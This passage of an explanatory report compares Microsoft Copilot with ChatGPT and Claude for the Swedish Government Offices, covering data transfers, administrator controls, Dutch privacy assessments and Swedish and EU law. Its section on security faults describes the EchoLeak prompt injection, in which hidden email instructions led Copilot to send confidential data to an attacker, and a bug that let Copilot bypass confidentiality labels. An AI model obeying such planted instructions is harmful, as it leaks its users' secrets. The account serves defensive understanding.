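If the court annulled the framework, customers of all three companies would have to re-examine their transfers. Those with European processing would have fewer to examine, which would favour Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise over a direct Claude contract. However, remote access from the United States can also count as a transfer.

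In the fishing draft, however, the framework protects only the two named officials, and it does not stop an American court from issuing an order under the CLOUD Act.

### How far Microsoft's safeguards go

Microsoft has responded to these concerns with European control over remote access, encryption keys that the customer holds, and a promise to fight government demands in court.

Microsoft's control over remote access is called Data Guardian. As Microsoft described it in November 2025, the system would route all remote access by its engineers through the EU, where a Europe-based operator could watch and, if necessary, stop it. The system would record each session in a log that nobody can secretly alter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reported on 20 October 2026, six days before the Swedish block, that Microsoft was rolling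 out this oversight with European partners. Whether it already covered the Government Offices' Copilot is unknown.

Data Guardian would close much of the gap that remote access leaves in the EU Data Boundary. If an engineer in the United States opened a Swedish file, someone in Europe could see and interrupt the access. The outcome is less clear if a US court orders Microsoft itself to produce the file. An operator independent of Microsoft might refuse to let the engineer in, and Microsoft could then argue that it no longer controls the data. But Microsoft still writes and updates the software that runs the service, so a court might reject that argument.

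Microsoft has also set up a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres, but this does not change who owns the company. In France and Germany it goes further, offering its products through Bleu and Delos, partner clouds that are locally owned and operated. The November 2025 announcement named no such cloud for Sweden.

Customer-held keys protect stored text well. If the Government Offices kept the key to their files on their own hardware in Stockholm, anyone who copied the encrypted fishing draft from a disk would be unable to read it. The Government Offices could also withdraw the key if they fell out with Microsoft.

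The protection is much weaker while Copilot is working. A language model cannot shorten encrypted text, so the service has to decrypt the draft with the key and pass it to the model. At that moment the text is readable inside a system that Microsoft operates. Microsoft's strictest option, Double Key Encryption, avoids this by keeping one of two keys out of Microsoft's reach, but then Copilot cannot read or summarize the document either.

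Confidential computing could narrow the gap, because the processor shields data even from the company that runs the server. Microsoft did not offer it for Copilot in its November 2025 announcement.

Anthropic also plans to offer customer-held keys, for Claude logs that business customers keep in their own storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. These keys have the same limit as Microsoft's, because Claude must also read a prompt before answering it.

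Since 2020, Microsoft has promised to challenge government demands for public-sector customers' data wherever it has lawful grounds. The promise is credible, since the company spent more than four years fighting in court over the Dublin emails. But a challenge can fail, and in the Dublin case Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. For a ministry, the main benefit may be extra time, along with a chance to learn about the demand if no secrecy order prevents it.

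Copilot also stores its conversations, so a court could order Microsoft to produce a draft that an official pasted in months earlier. OpenAI would have much less to produce from an API customer with zero data retention, although an order could still cover future prompts as they arrived. On data retention alone, the blocked company's API could therefore expose Swedish documents to American law less than the approved Copilot does.

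## How Copilot works inside an organisation's existing Microsoft systems

Copilot's integration with Microsoft's other products could distinguish it from ChatGPT and Claude more clearly than where data is processed. An employer that keeps its email and documents in Microsoft 365 has already set up accounts, access rights and logging there, and Copilot uses all of these.

The Government Offices have not publicly given Copilot's integration with existing Microsoft systems as a reason for keeping it. TT, Il Post, Dolejš and InternetUA do not report whether the Government Offices use Microsoft 365 for email and files, which licences they hold or what data they allow in Microsoft's cloud.

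Both work versions of Copilot require a work account, which belongs to a tenant, the separate area of Microsoft's cloud that one organisation administers. Since the Government Offices approved Copilot, they almost certainly have a tenant. But it may contain little more than a staff directory, while email and documents stay on the organisation's own servers. Copilot would then have almost nothing to search, and many of the benefits and dangers of integration would disappear.

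When Skatteverket, the Swedish Tax Agency, was considering Microsoft's cloud services, its working group met other authorities, banks and organisations. Some had decided to use Microsoft 365, but all of those limited how staff could use it and which data they could put there. If the Government Offices do the same, Copilot may not have access to their most sensitive negotiating papers.

### One request from sign-in to log

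Suppose the official working on the fishing quotas has a full Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and the ministry keeps its email and files in Microsoft 365. The official asks Copilot to summarise where the talks stand, without pasting in the draft.

An official signs in to Copilot with a work account that the employer controls. The employer can require a second proof of identity, refuse sign-ins from unknown devices and close the account when the official leaves.

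Before Copilot sends the question to a model, it searches the organisation's emails, files, meetings and chats through Microsoft Graph, the system that connects Microsoft's services to this material. The search might find the latest draft, an email from Sweden's representation in Brussels and the notes of Tuesday's meeting. Copilot adds the relevant passages to the question and sends both to the model. According to Microsoft, it shows users only material they have permission to view, so an official at the Ministry of Culture who asked the same question should get a much less detailed answer.

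The model writes a summary, and Copilot checks it before the official sees it. According to Microsoft, this stage includes further searches of Graph and checks for responsible AI, security, compliance and privacy. The answer normally links to the documents it draws on, so the official can open the draft and verify a figure.

Copilot then stores the question and answer, and Microsoft's audit system logs who used Copilot, when and in which program, and which files it drew on. The log does not include the conversation, but authorised administrators can find that with Microsoft's search tools for investigations. If the fallback position later appeared in a newspaper, the ministry could check whose Copilot requests had drawn on the draft.

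Copilot Chat uses the same work account, but without the full licence it does not search the organisation's files by itself. It answers mostly from the web and from what the official pastes, uploads or has open.

Microsoft has renamed the app "Copilot" but kept the two products separate, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot for staff*, a page for employees of the Swedish medical university Karolinska Institutet. Two colleagues could therefore both say they use Copilot when only one has an assistant that can search the organisation's files.

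The Government Offices seem likely to redirect most staff to Copilot Chat, which would give those officials the employer-controlled account and the log, but not the search.

The employer has neither when an official uses a private account in a browser. It may see from its network records that a computer connected to ChatGPT, but it would not normally see what the official pasted.

An employer's administrators can still set rules in Microsoft's Edge browser that stop staff from sending sensitive data to any generative AI app (Microsoft, 2026). A feature Microsoft added in spring 2026 lets blocked users switch to Copilot and send the same prompt there.

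Microsoft's feature resembles the redirect at the Government Offices, except that it is triggered by a sensitive prompt rather than when someone opens a blocked site. The Government Offices may well have set up their redirect differently.

To leave ChatGPT open and block only sensitive text, the Government Offices would have needed a filter that could recognise such text. A filter can spot a personal identity number fairly easily, but a fallback negotiating position on herring is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary prose.

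### What an administrator can control

The table shows controls that Microsoft offered to organisations with the necessary licences. It is unknown whether the Government Offices' undisclosed safeguards include any of them.

| Control | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Limit Copilot's search to what the user may open | Existing permissions may be too broad |
| Sensitivity labels | Mark a file or email, for example as confidential, and can encrypt it | Someone, or an automatic rule, has to apply the right label |
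| Data loss prevention rules | Stop Copilot from processing items with chosen labels | An unlabelled item can slip through |
| Audit log | Records who used Copilot and which files it drew on | Helps only after the event |
| Retention policies | Delete stored prompts and answers after a set period | Do not cover Microsoft's own diagnostic data |

Labels and blocking rules work best together. A ministry could label the fishing draft "confidential" and then block Copilot from processing anything with that label. Officials could still open and edit the draft.

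Microsoft compared how Copilot and rival assistants handled labelled, encrypted files. Copilot did not process a file when a rule forbade it. Some rivals did not either, because they could not decrypt the file, but at least one decrypted a preview and did not apply the rule. When a label restricted extracting text from an open file, Copilot did not process the file, while at least one rival summarised it.

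Microsoft made this comparison using its own labels and rules, which favours Copilot. A tool that cannot open an encrypted file also cannot expose its contents. Still, a ministry that has already labelled its documents has good reason to expect Copilot to recognise the labels, and it would have to test whether another assistant did.

ChatGPT Enterprise has administrator controls too, but a Microsoft customer that bought it would probably have to assess it separately. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a formal study of the risks, when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to the people concerned.

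An existing Microsoft customer can assess Copilot's privacy risks in stages. New Zealand's Public Service Commission did this under the country's own privacy law. Its *PSC M365 Copilot Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) relies on the commission's earlier assessment of Microsoft 365 and examines only whether adding Copilot materially changes the risks. Microsoft also gives public bodies a template, *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), which broadly follows a sample from Ireland's data protection authority.

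Assessing Copilot can still take considerable work. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish state's data protection assessment of Copilot by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, runs to 245 pages. The two agencies finished a first version on 1 December 2025 and a second less than three months later.

### Files that too many people can open

Copilot's search can expose a document without breaking any access rule. Suppose someone saved the fishing draft in a folder that every ministry can open, but nobody outside the fisheries team knew where to look. If an official at another ministry then asks Copilot about Sweden's plans for the coming EU talks, the answer could include the fallback position.

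This problem is called oversharing. According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, organisations underestimate it more often than any other Copilot risk. Staff may come across personnel documents or strategy papers that they could always have opened but would never have found.

*Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from the Dutch municipalities' information security service (IBD), contains a stronger warning. It states that Copilot can reach poorly restricted documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, even if the user lacks the necessary access. Taken literally, this contradicts Microsoft's statement that Copilot shows users only what they have permission to view. IBD more likely meant that the system lets users read documents they have no good reason to read.

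Microsoft advises customers to use its permission settings to give the right people access to the right content. Those settings also cover people outside the organisation given access through shared channels in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program.

Copilot had fewer protections against oversharing when it was new. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, written 42 months after the launch, Redmond (2026) called the initial lack of guardrails "staggering". Microsoft has since added tools, including one that lets administrators keep selected SharePoint sites out of Copilot's general search.

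*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reported in July that two-thirds of organisations in a survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled introducing Copilot because they feared it could expose confidential data. CoreView, the company behind the survey, sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and so has an interest in the result.

On this risk, ChatGPT or Claude in a browser is safer than the full version of Copilot, because it has access only to what the official gives it. Copilot Chat shares most of this advantage. ChatGPT and Claude can also be connected to an organisation's files, and would then pose much the same risk.

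The Government Offices could have dealt with oversharing by checking who can open which folders before they issued full licences. That is slow work in an organisation with about a dozen ministries and years of accumulated files. They have not said whether they did this.

### Security faults since 2025

Permissions and labels help only as long as Copilot follows them, and since 2025 Microsoft has had to fix several serious faults.

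In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions for the assistant. If an employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot's search could pick up the email, and the model could follow the instructions as though they came from the employee. It could then send confidential text to the attacker through a web link that loaded automatically, so the employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

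EchoLeak was a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. It was dangerous because Copilot brings strangers' emails and internal documents together in one request. An assistant that sees only one pasted document gives an attacker much less to steal. If a ministry connected ChatGPT or Claude to its mailboxes, it would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

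The next fault affected the labels and blocking rules themselves. On 21 January 2026 customers began reporting that Copilot was summarising emails labelled confidential, even where the employer had set a rule against it. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that the fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. However, a thread in the Sent folder can also include messages from other people.

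OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, may overstate the harm when it refers to resulting privacy breaches. The folders were in the user's own mailbox, so Copilot probably summarised emails for people who could already read them. But it also processed text that the employer's rules specifically barred it from using. A ministry would have been wrong to rely on such a rule to protect the fishing draft that January.

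Several reports named Copilot Chat as the affected product. Microsoft's statement mentioned the "work tab", the part of the chat that searches the organisation's data, so officials without the full licence were probably less exposed.

In June 2026 Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-42824) that could let attackers obtain sensitive business information remotely, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Kritiek zero-daylek in Microsoft 365 Copilot gedicht*. Gerke's *Microsoft 365* also reports a Copilot data leak that needed only one click, which may be the same flaw.

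Microsoft fixed the June flaw on its own systems, so customers did not have to install anything. This approach protects every customer quickly, including those with overworked IT departments. But a ministry largely has to trust Microsoft's account of how long a flaw existed and whether anyone exploited it. The same is true of ChatGPT and Claude, which also run on their suppliers' systems.

These faults show that the Government Offices could not treat Copilot as safe merely because it works within Microsoft 365. They do not mean that Copilot is less secure than the blocked assistants, since researchers have good reason to look for weaknesses in a product with many business users and access to valuable data.

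### The Dutch assessment

Since 2024, Dutch public bodies have been assessing how Copilot handles personal data, and they have published their ratings. The consultancy Privacy Company worked on the assessment with the two organisations that commissioned it: SLM, the part of the Ministry of Justice that manages the Dutch state's dealings with large software suppliers, and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research.

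A December 2024 assessment rated four of Copilot's risks as high. The first was that Copilot could produce inaccurate or incomplete personal data, for example by attributing a remark to the wrong negotiator. The second was Microsoft's retention of data about how people used Copilot. The other two concerned how openly Microsoft explained what data it collected about users and how fully it answered people who asked to see their own.

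According to SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025), organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the rules, though talks with Microsoft in January 2025 might change that. SLM had also begun studying Copilot's effects on fundamental rights but paused because it needed additional methods for this kind of AI. SURF likewise advised against using Copilot for now, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

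SURF lowered its risk rating for Copilot in September 2025 after extensive negotiations with Microsoft, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Two of the four high risks became medium and the other two became low. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks in total.

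Microsoft had added a filter against "workplace harms", meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their workplace messages. It had also announced improvements to the user interface. The assessors wanted more information about the filtering and a way to adjust it or turn it off. They also thought 18 months was too long for Microsoft to keep pseudonymised data about Copilot use. An employer can set a retention policy that deletes prompts and answers sooner, but this does not shorten the 18-month period for usage data.

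The low ratings applied only if organisations wrote clear rules for using generative AI, chose the recommended privacy settings and seriously monitored the quality of work done with Copilot. One of those settings blocked Copilot's access to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. SURF still advised restraint, and the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

The latest reassessment left the advice unchanged, according to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026). Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands, wrote on 27 May that accuracy and the 18-month retention period remained medium risks. Microsoft maintains that customers can use Copilot in compliance with EU data protection law. It argues that users should check the answers themselves, which leaves employers to make sure that staff do so. It also says that the diagnostic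 data keeps the service secure and working and contains no customer content.

Kimmijser presented the result as support for using Copilot, but SURF was more reserved. *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reported that SURF still saw some privacy risks in September 2026. The University of Twente nevertheless planned a trial of the full version with 250 employees. Its information security chief, Henk Swaters, said that many staff already used AI products the university did not provide, and that it was better to offer a safe version than to hold people back. Wettercrantz's notice had a similar aim, but Swaters did not present Copilot as a permanent choice and said that the university had licences with several suppliers.

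The Dutch ratings would only partly help the Government Offices because they concern personal data. They give little indication of whether Copilot would protect other secrets, such as a fallback position in negotiations on fishing quotas. Copilot also mishandled confidential emails in the period between the two most recent ratings, yet neither of the remaining medium risks concerns security faults.

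Kimmijser also wrote that Copilot was the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full assessment of this kind. If so, a cautious public body could look up Copilot's known weaknesses and recommended settings, but would have had to work out more of this itself for ChatGPT or Claude. The Government Offices have not said whether they used the Dutch assessment in their own review.

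## What Swedish secrecy law and EU law require of each tool

Copilot almost certainly had no legal status in October 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude lacked. Swedish secrecy law, the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation) and the EU AI Act all set conditions for using an outside supplier, and none favours Microsoft over OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither Wettercrantz's quoted words nor the press accounts name a law as the reason for the block, so its legal grounds can only be inferred.

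There appears to be no certificate or official list that settles the matter for AI assistants in Swedish offices. The EU's cybersecurity agency drafted a certification scheme for cloud services in 2020, but the EU had still not adopted it at the start of 2026. The GDPR also allows certificates, but they leave the customer responsible for its choice of supplier. The Swedish Armed Forces approve encryption for classified information, which is a much narrower task than approving an AI assistant.

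The Swedish state also negotiates framework agreements that make software easier to buy. But according to a preparatory study that the state procurement site Avropa published for an agreement on web-based office software, each authority has the final responsibility, especially where an outside company would handle its information. The Government Offices therefore approved Copilot internally, and they could approve another assistant the same way.

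### When sending text to a supplier counts as disclosure

The Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act forbids authorities from disclosing secret information, whether orally, by handing over a document or in any other way. An official who pastes a secret memo into an AI assistant sends it to the supplier, though people there may never read it. For years Swedish authorities disagreed about whether this counted as disclosure.

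The milder view drew on a 1991 Supreme Court case about a company that was storing binders of secret documents. The court asked whether the circumstances gave reason to expect that an outsider would read the documents. Under that test, an authority could argue that it had disclosed nothing if the supplier had promised not to look and was unlikely to. eSam, a cooperation programme for Swedish public authorities, took roughly this position in 2015.

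In October 2018, a few months after the United States passed the CLOUD Act, eSam published a much stricter opinion. According to the American Chamber of Commerce in Sweden (AmCham), the opinion treated information as disclosed if foreign rules could force the supplier to hand it over without a basis in Swedish law or an international agreement. A supplier's ownership could be enough to subject it to such rules. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all fit this description equally well.

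The opinion was not binding, but other authorities reasoned similarly. In its white paper *Molntjänster i samhällsbärande verksamhet*, the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) took the strict view that the law barred some public cloud services from handling secret information. The article *Mitigating the risk of US surveillance for public sector services* described the result as a "deadlock" in which Swedish authorities could not readily use American cloud companies.

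The government inquiry It-driftsutredningen went further in January 2021. Its report, *Säker och kostnadseffektiv it-drift* (2021), concluded that an authority always discloses information when it outsources the handling of that information, regardless of encryption, a supplier's promise of secrecy or the CLOUD Act.

The inquiry found the 1991 test a poor fit for outsourcing. It gave the example of an official who briefly leaves a secret paper in a train compartment. Under the test, the official discloses the paper only if there was reason to expect an unauthorised person to read it. An authority that outsources, however, has formally decided to give an outsider access.

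On this reading, giving information to a supplier counts as disclosure whether the supplier is Swedish or American. The reading also meant that many authorities needed a legal exception. Of the state agencies that answered the inquiry's survey, 80 per cent handled information covered by secrecy rules in their core work.

### The refusal of Teams in 2021

The Tax Agency and the Enforcement Authority applied the earlier law strictly, and on 3 May 2021 they decided not to replace Skype with Microsoft Teams for video meetings. According to Skatteverket's *Inledande utredning avseende Microsoft 365* (2024), the Tax Agency had found no lawful way to use Teams that would meet its needs. It had assumed that Microsoft would have access to much of what staff shared, and it saw a risk that Microsoft would pass some of this to American intelligence services or investigators. An assistant that reads whole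 documents would probably have failed the same test.

In February 2024 a working group from the two authorities reached the opposite conclusion, at least provisionally. By then the law had changed, and Teams could now protect group calls with end-to-end encryption, so that only the participants could follow them. The group also had practical reasons to look again, since more staff worked remotely and the alternatives to Microsoft had proved difficult to put in place.

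But the group had assessed only a minimal version of Teams, Microsoft's office programs and its sign-in service, and it warned against using the result to justify anything else. End-to-end encryption solved the secrecy problem by keeping Microsoft from reading the content, but such encryption is not an option with Copilot. The 2024 assessment would therefore have given the Government Offices little support for approving Copilot.

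### The exception in force since July 2023

Parliament ended much of the uncertainty with a provision that took effect on 1 July 2023. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i offentlighets- och sekretesslagen (2009:400)* (2023) allows an authority to give secret information to a company whose only task is to process or store it technically on the authority's behalf, unless the circumstances make disclosure unsuitable.

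The bill behind the provision, Regeringen's *Sekretessgenombrott vid utlämnande för teknisk bearbetning eller teknisk lagring av uppgifter* (2023), confirmed that information counts as disclosed once a supplier has access to it. The government departed from the inquiry by treating encrypted information as not disclosed if the supplier lacks the technical means to break the encryption. This exception helps with stored files but not with prompts, so an official who sends secret text to any of the three assistants is disclosing it and needs legal support for doing so.

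The words "on the authority's behalf" rule out personal accounts. If an official opens one with ChatGPT, Claude or the consumer version of Copilot, the authority has not given the supplier a task, so the exception cannot apply. This is the part of the law closest to Wettercrantz's objection to services "without agreements". InternetUA paraphrased the objection as being about developers that have no official agreements with the authority. That fits this reading, although Wettercrantz is not reported to have cited the provision.

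It is harder to say whether an AI assistant does "only" technical processing. The bill's broad list of examples includes new functions, integration with other services, support and security testing. The supplier's staff may see readable text if their work requires it. The government expected the term's meaning to change with the technology.

But the government intended the exception for the running of IT systems, not for every service with a digital element. An assistant that drafts a negotiating brief does more than keep a system running. The Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency had complained that the wording was too narrow, while Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had asked for a clearer definition. The government declined to change the wording, and the bill does not discuss generative AI.

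The more convincing reading is that an assistant can qualify for the exception if the supplier processes prompts only to carry out the customer's requests. The software then processes the text on the authority's instructions, much as an email or document system does. A supplier that trained its own models on the text would fall outside the exception because it would be using the text for its own purposes. Swedish courts do not appear to have settled the question, so a cautious authority could reasonably decide not to use any cloud assistant for secret text.

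The authority must also judge whether the disclosure is unsuitable. The government considered exempting especially sensitive kinds of information altogether but found it too difficult to draw the line. It chose an overall assessment instead, covering among other things:

- how sensitive the information is, and how much of it there is
- how the supplier protects it, and whether law or contract binds the supplier to secrecy
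- whether the contract could cost the authority control of the information
- where the supplier handles it, and which subcontractors could gain access
- the national and international security situation.

These factors could favour Copilot somewhat because of the Government Offices' undisclosed safeguards and, compared with a direct contract with Anthropic, because it processes data in Europe. But the authority would apply the same test to each assistant and could reach different answers for different kinds of documents.

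The exception applies to authorities, so a private supplier cannot rely on it to pass information to subcontractors. The authority therefore has to consider the whole chain of companies before it sends anything. For example, if an administrator turned on another company's model inside Copilot, the original assessment might no longer hold.

A 2020 law imposes a duty of secrecy on people who work for such suppliers, and since July 2023 that duty has overridden their right to give the information to the media. The law should deter a technician in Stockholm, but Swedish authorities might struggle to prosecute an engineer in Seattle.

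eSam has accepted the new rule without giving American services a general clearance. eSam's *Uppdatering kring adekvansbeslutet i en turbulent tid* (2025) advises authorities to bring lawyers, security specialists and IT staff together to follow changes in a supplier's ownership, subcontractors, functions and terms.

### Classified information and the cybersecurity law

The Protective Security Act applies to information that could harm Sweden's security if disclosed, and divides it into four classes by how much damage disclosure could do. Some secret documents, including many about foreign relations, don't fall into any of these classes.

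The 2023 exception does not override the Protective Security Act. The government noted in the bill that an authority may have to make a special security assessment, test whether the arrangement is suitable and consult a supervisory authority before an outsider can gain access to classified information. For the higher classes, the authority normally also needs a protective security agreement, which sets out how the supplier must protect the information and vet its staff. An ordinary business contract with Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic does not include these terms.

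Some public bodies have forbidden staff to store security-classified information in cloud services, including Locum (2021), which manages hospital buildings for Region Stockholm. This was Locum's own rule, but it is an understandable way to avoid a difficult assessment of each service.

Sweden's new Cybersecurity Act, which implements the EU's NIS2 directive, took effect on 15 January 2026. Organisations it covers must manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The inquiry that prepared the act proposed exempting the Government Offices, and the final version appears to have kept that exemption. Either way, the act regulates how organisations protect their systems and does not approve individual AI tools.

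### Whether prompts are public records

Anyone in Sweden can ask to see an authority's public records, which can include electronic texts. Under the Freedom of the Press Act, a document becomes a public record when the authority holds it and has either received it or finished drawing it up. The authority may still have to keep some or all of the record secret.

A prompt stored in the authority's own part of Microsoft's cloud is probably a document that the authority holds, since it can retrieve the text. But a request to shorten a draft is usually part of unfinished work, and drafts and notes do not normally become public records unless the authority archives them or sends them out. Most prompts would therefore remain internal, though one that recorded how an official reached a decision might have to be kept with the case.

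In its study of Microsoft 365, Skatteverket reasoned that documents probably count as sent out if Microsoft does more with them than technical processing or storage. They would then also count as drawn up in the legal sense, which would make them public records. The study did not cover prompts, but by the same reasoning, an official who pasted an internal draft into a personal account could accidentally make it a public record.

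Personal accounts also make it harder for an authority to answer requests for its records. It has to answer promptly and cannot pass that responsibility to a supplier, but it has no access to an employee's private chat history.

Logs are more likely than prompts to be public records. Skatteverket thought the logs Microsoft creates while delivering its services were probably the agency's own records. If so, Copilot's log of who used the assistant and when could also be a public record, and a journalist could ask for it.

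An authority can delete public records only under rules or decisions from the National Archives. It must also require the supplier in writing to follow the archive rules, and secure a right of inspection for itself and the National Archives. The Tax Agency's working group saw a difficulty in that Microsoft's standard settings would in practice determine when diagnostic logs were deleted. OpenAI and Anthropic also set standard retention periods, so buying from them would raise the same difficulty.

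### Personal data and official guidance

Article 28 of the GDPR requires the supplier, called the "processor", to offer sufficient guarantees that it will protect the data. It also sets out what a data processing agreement must cover, including confidentiality, subprocessors, audits and the return or deletion of the data. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer such agreements to business customers.

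A supplier that uses the data for its own purposes becomes responsible for that use itself, and the authority then needs a separate legal basis for handing the data over. It-driftsutredningen pointed out that Swedish secrecy law can also make personal data secret if there is reason to believe that the recipient will handle it in breach of the GDPR.

Swedish opinion is divided on what counts as a sufficient guarantee from an American company. The Tax Agency's working group argued that the supplier must offer security appropriate to the risk, but need not promise that data will never reach the US authorities. Cleura's *Comment on the Swedish Tax Agency’s memorandum on M365 and Teams* objected that American surveillance laws are not EU or member-state law, so a company that must obey them cannot promise to act only as the GDPR permits, and perhaps no public authority can use it as a processor.

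Cleura competes with Microsoft in cloud services, but its argument is serious, because the GDPR lets a processor depart from its instructions only when EU or national law requires it. The working group's reading is closer to the wording of Article 28, which requires "sufficient" guarantees. The dispute matters little for the Government Offices' choice, because if Cleura is right, they should not be using Copilot for personal data either.

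The January 2025 national guidelines on generative AI are only advice, so they cannot lift secrecy or replace an authority's own assessment. IMY, one of the two authorities that produced them, also enforces the GDPR and can fine a Swedish authority up to 10 million kronor.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act assigns duties according to what a company or organisation does with AI. Since 2 August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document how their models work, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material.

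Suppliers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Suppliers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

OpenAI and Anthropic have these duties because they develop the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Microsoft has them for the general-purpose models it develops itself. Copilot relies largely on other companies' models, so there Microsoft is mainly the supplier of a finished system, a role with lighter duties under the act. All three companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meeting the act's duties does not certify that a service can keep a ministry's secrets.

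Organisations that use AI have fewer duties. From 2 February 2025 they had to make sure their staff understood it well enough, though the Commission later proposed softening this requirement. Stricter rules apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who receives benefits. The stricter rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone most of them until 2 December 2027. Summarising a memo or tightening a speech is not a high-risk use, whichever assistant is used.

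### Three documents on one official's desk

Suppose an official has a draft press release about a new marine reserve, a memo on Sweden's fallback position in the fishing talks and a classified report on the protection of a naval base. The table shows what the law would probably allow. The Government Offices' own block has also applied since 26 October, and it is stricter than the law for the press release.

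| Document | Personal ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot account | Business version of any of the three, under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Draft press release | Yes, if it contains nothing secret and no personal data | Yes, with a GDPR contract for any personal data |
| Memo under foreign-affairs secrecy | No | Possibly, after an assessment of secrecy and suitability |
| Security-classified report | No | No, under ordinary business terms |

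The press release is the easiest case because the ministry intends to publish it. But it probably names the minister and a press secretary, and even public names are personal data. The official could remove the names before using a personal account, or leave them in when using a business service. Some releases are also secret until publication, such as one about a budget measure that could move markets.

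Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as a ministry would normally do with a press release.

Information in the fishing memo is secret if disclosing it could be expected to disturb Sweden's relations with other countries or otherwise harm Sweden. Disclosing a fallback position to the other side would clearly meet that test. Disclosing it to a supplier bound to secrecy may be less harmful, and It-driftsutredningen accepted that confidentiality terms and encryption can count when an authority assesses the harm. The ministry could therefore conclude that secrecy does not prevent this disclosure. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the 2023 exception.

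Both routes are open to Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, provided the ministry has a suitable agreement and has assessed the service. The other party to the talks could also matter, since it would be easier to justify sending an American company a memo about herring negotiations with Norway than one about a trade dispute with the United States. An official who instead pasted the memo into a personal account could be prosecuted for breach of confidentiality, which carries a fine or up to a year in prison.

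The classified report should stay out of all three assistants. The ministry could use AI on it only in a system that met the security requirements for the report's class, with vetted staff. If an outside supplier could gain access, the ministry would also need the agreements and consultations that the Protective Security Act requires. In practice, this probably means running a model on an isolated system that the state controls.

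## How the same OpenAI and Anthropic models still reach staff

Staff at the Government Offices can still reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by at least two routes. Some use both companies' models through Intric, a gateway platform that passes prompts to several models under the employer's own controls. Copilot also runs on OpenAI's models and can use Anthropic's. If the Government Offices had judged the models themselves unsafe, they would have had to close these routes too.

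### Who makes and hosts Intric

According to Dagens PS, Ekot reported that the Government Offices had developed the platform themselves. Dolejš repeated this and gave the platform's name as Intric. But Intric is also a Stockholm company that sells an AI platform under its own name. On 8 July 2026, the company announced that it had won the contract to supply the Government Offices with an AI platform (Intric, 2026).

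The company is almost certainly the maker, since both the name and the customer match. Ekot's version may still have some basis, because staff can use the platform to build their own assistants on the organisation's documents, and the contract includes installation on the customer's premises. Someone at the Government Offices could fairly have described the result as their own system.

The contract runs for one year and can be extended for another, according to IT-Branschen's *Intric Wins Procurement with the Government Offices for Suverän AI Platform*. About 80 municipalities, authorities and other organisations in the Nordic countries and Germany use the platform.

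The host of the Government Offices' version is not public. Their contract covers both Intric's cloud version and an on-premises installation, which would run on servers they control. Intric's *DPA Template*, which lists the companies that handle customers' data, names the Swedish company GleSys as host of the cloud version in Sweden. Intric also offers a version cut off from outside networks, but it could not reach OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so staff who use those models must have a connected version.

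TT and InternetUA both reported that only part of the staff can use the two companies' models this way. Neither said how many of the roughly 5,100 employees at the Government Offices have access or which jobs qualify. Intric said in its press release that employees would get access and mentioned no limit. The contract was less than four months old when the block began, so the Government Offices may still have been introducing the platform in stages.

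Cost is another possible reason. The University of Münster in Germany runs a similar platform. According to its *Available Models*, GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for the same amount of text, and only employees may use Astra. An organisation that pays by use has good reason to ration the most expensive models, even if it considers them safe.

### How a gateway handles a prompt

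Officials can sign in to Intric with their ordinary work accounts. Intric's *Users and Groups* lists Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, among the systems the platform supports. If the Government Offices use Entra for this, they depend on Microsoft to let staff into their Swedish platform.

The platform then applies the employer's rules. Administrators decide which models to enable, and they can divide the platform into workspaces with different security classes. In Intric's example, the "High security" class allows only models based in the EU. A ministry could let its press office use Claude and restrict the fisheries team to a model on Swedish servers.

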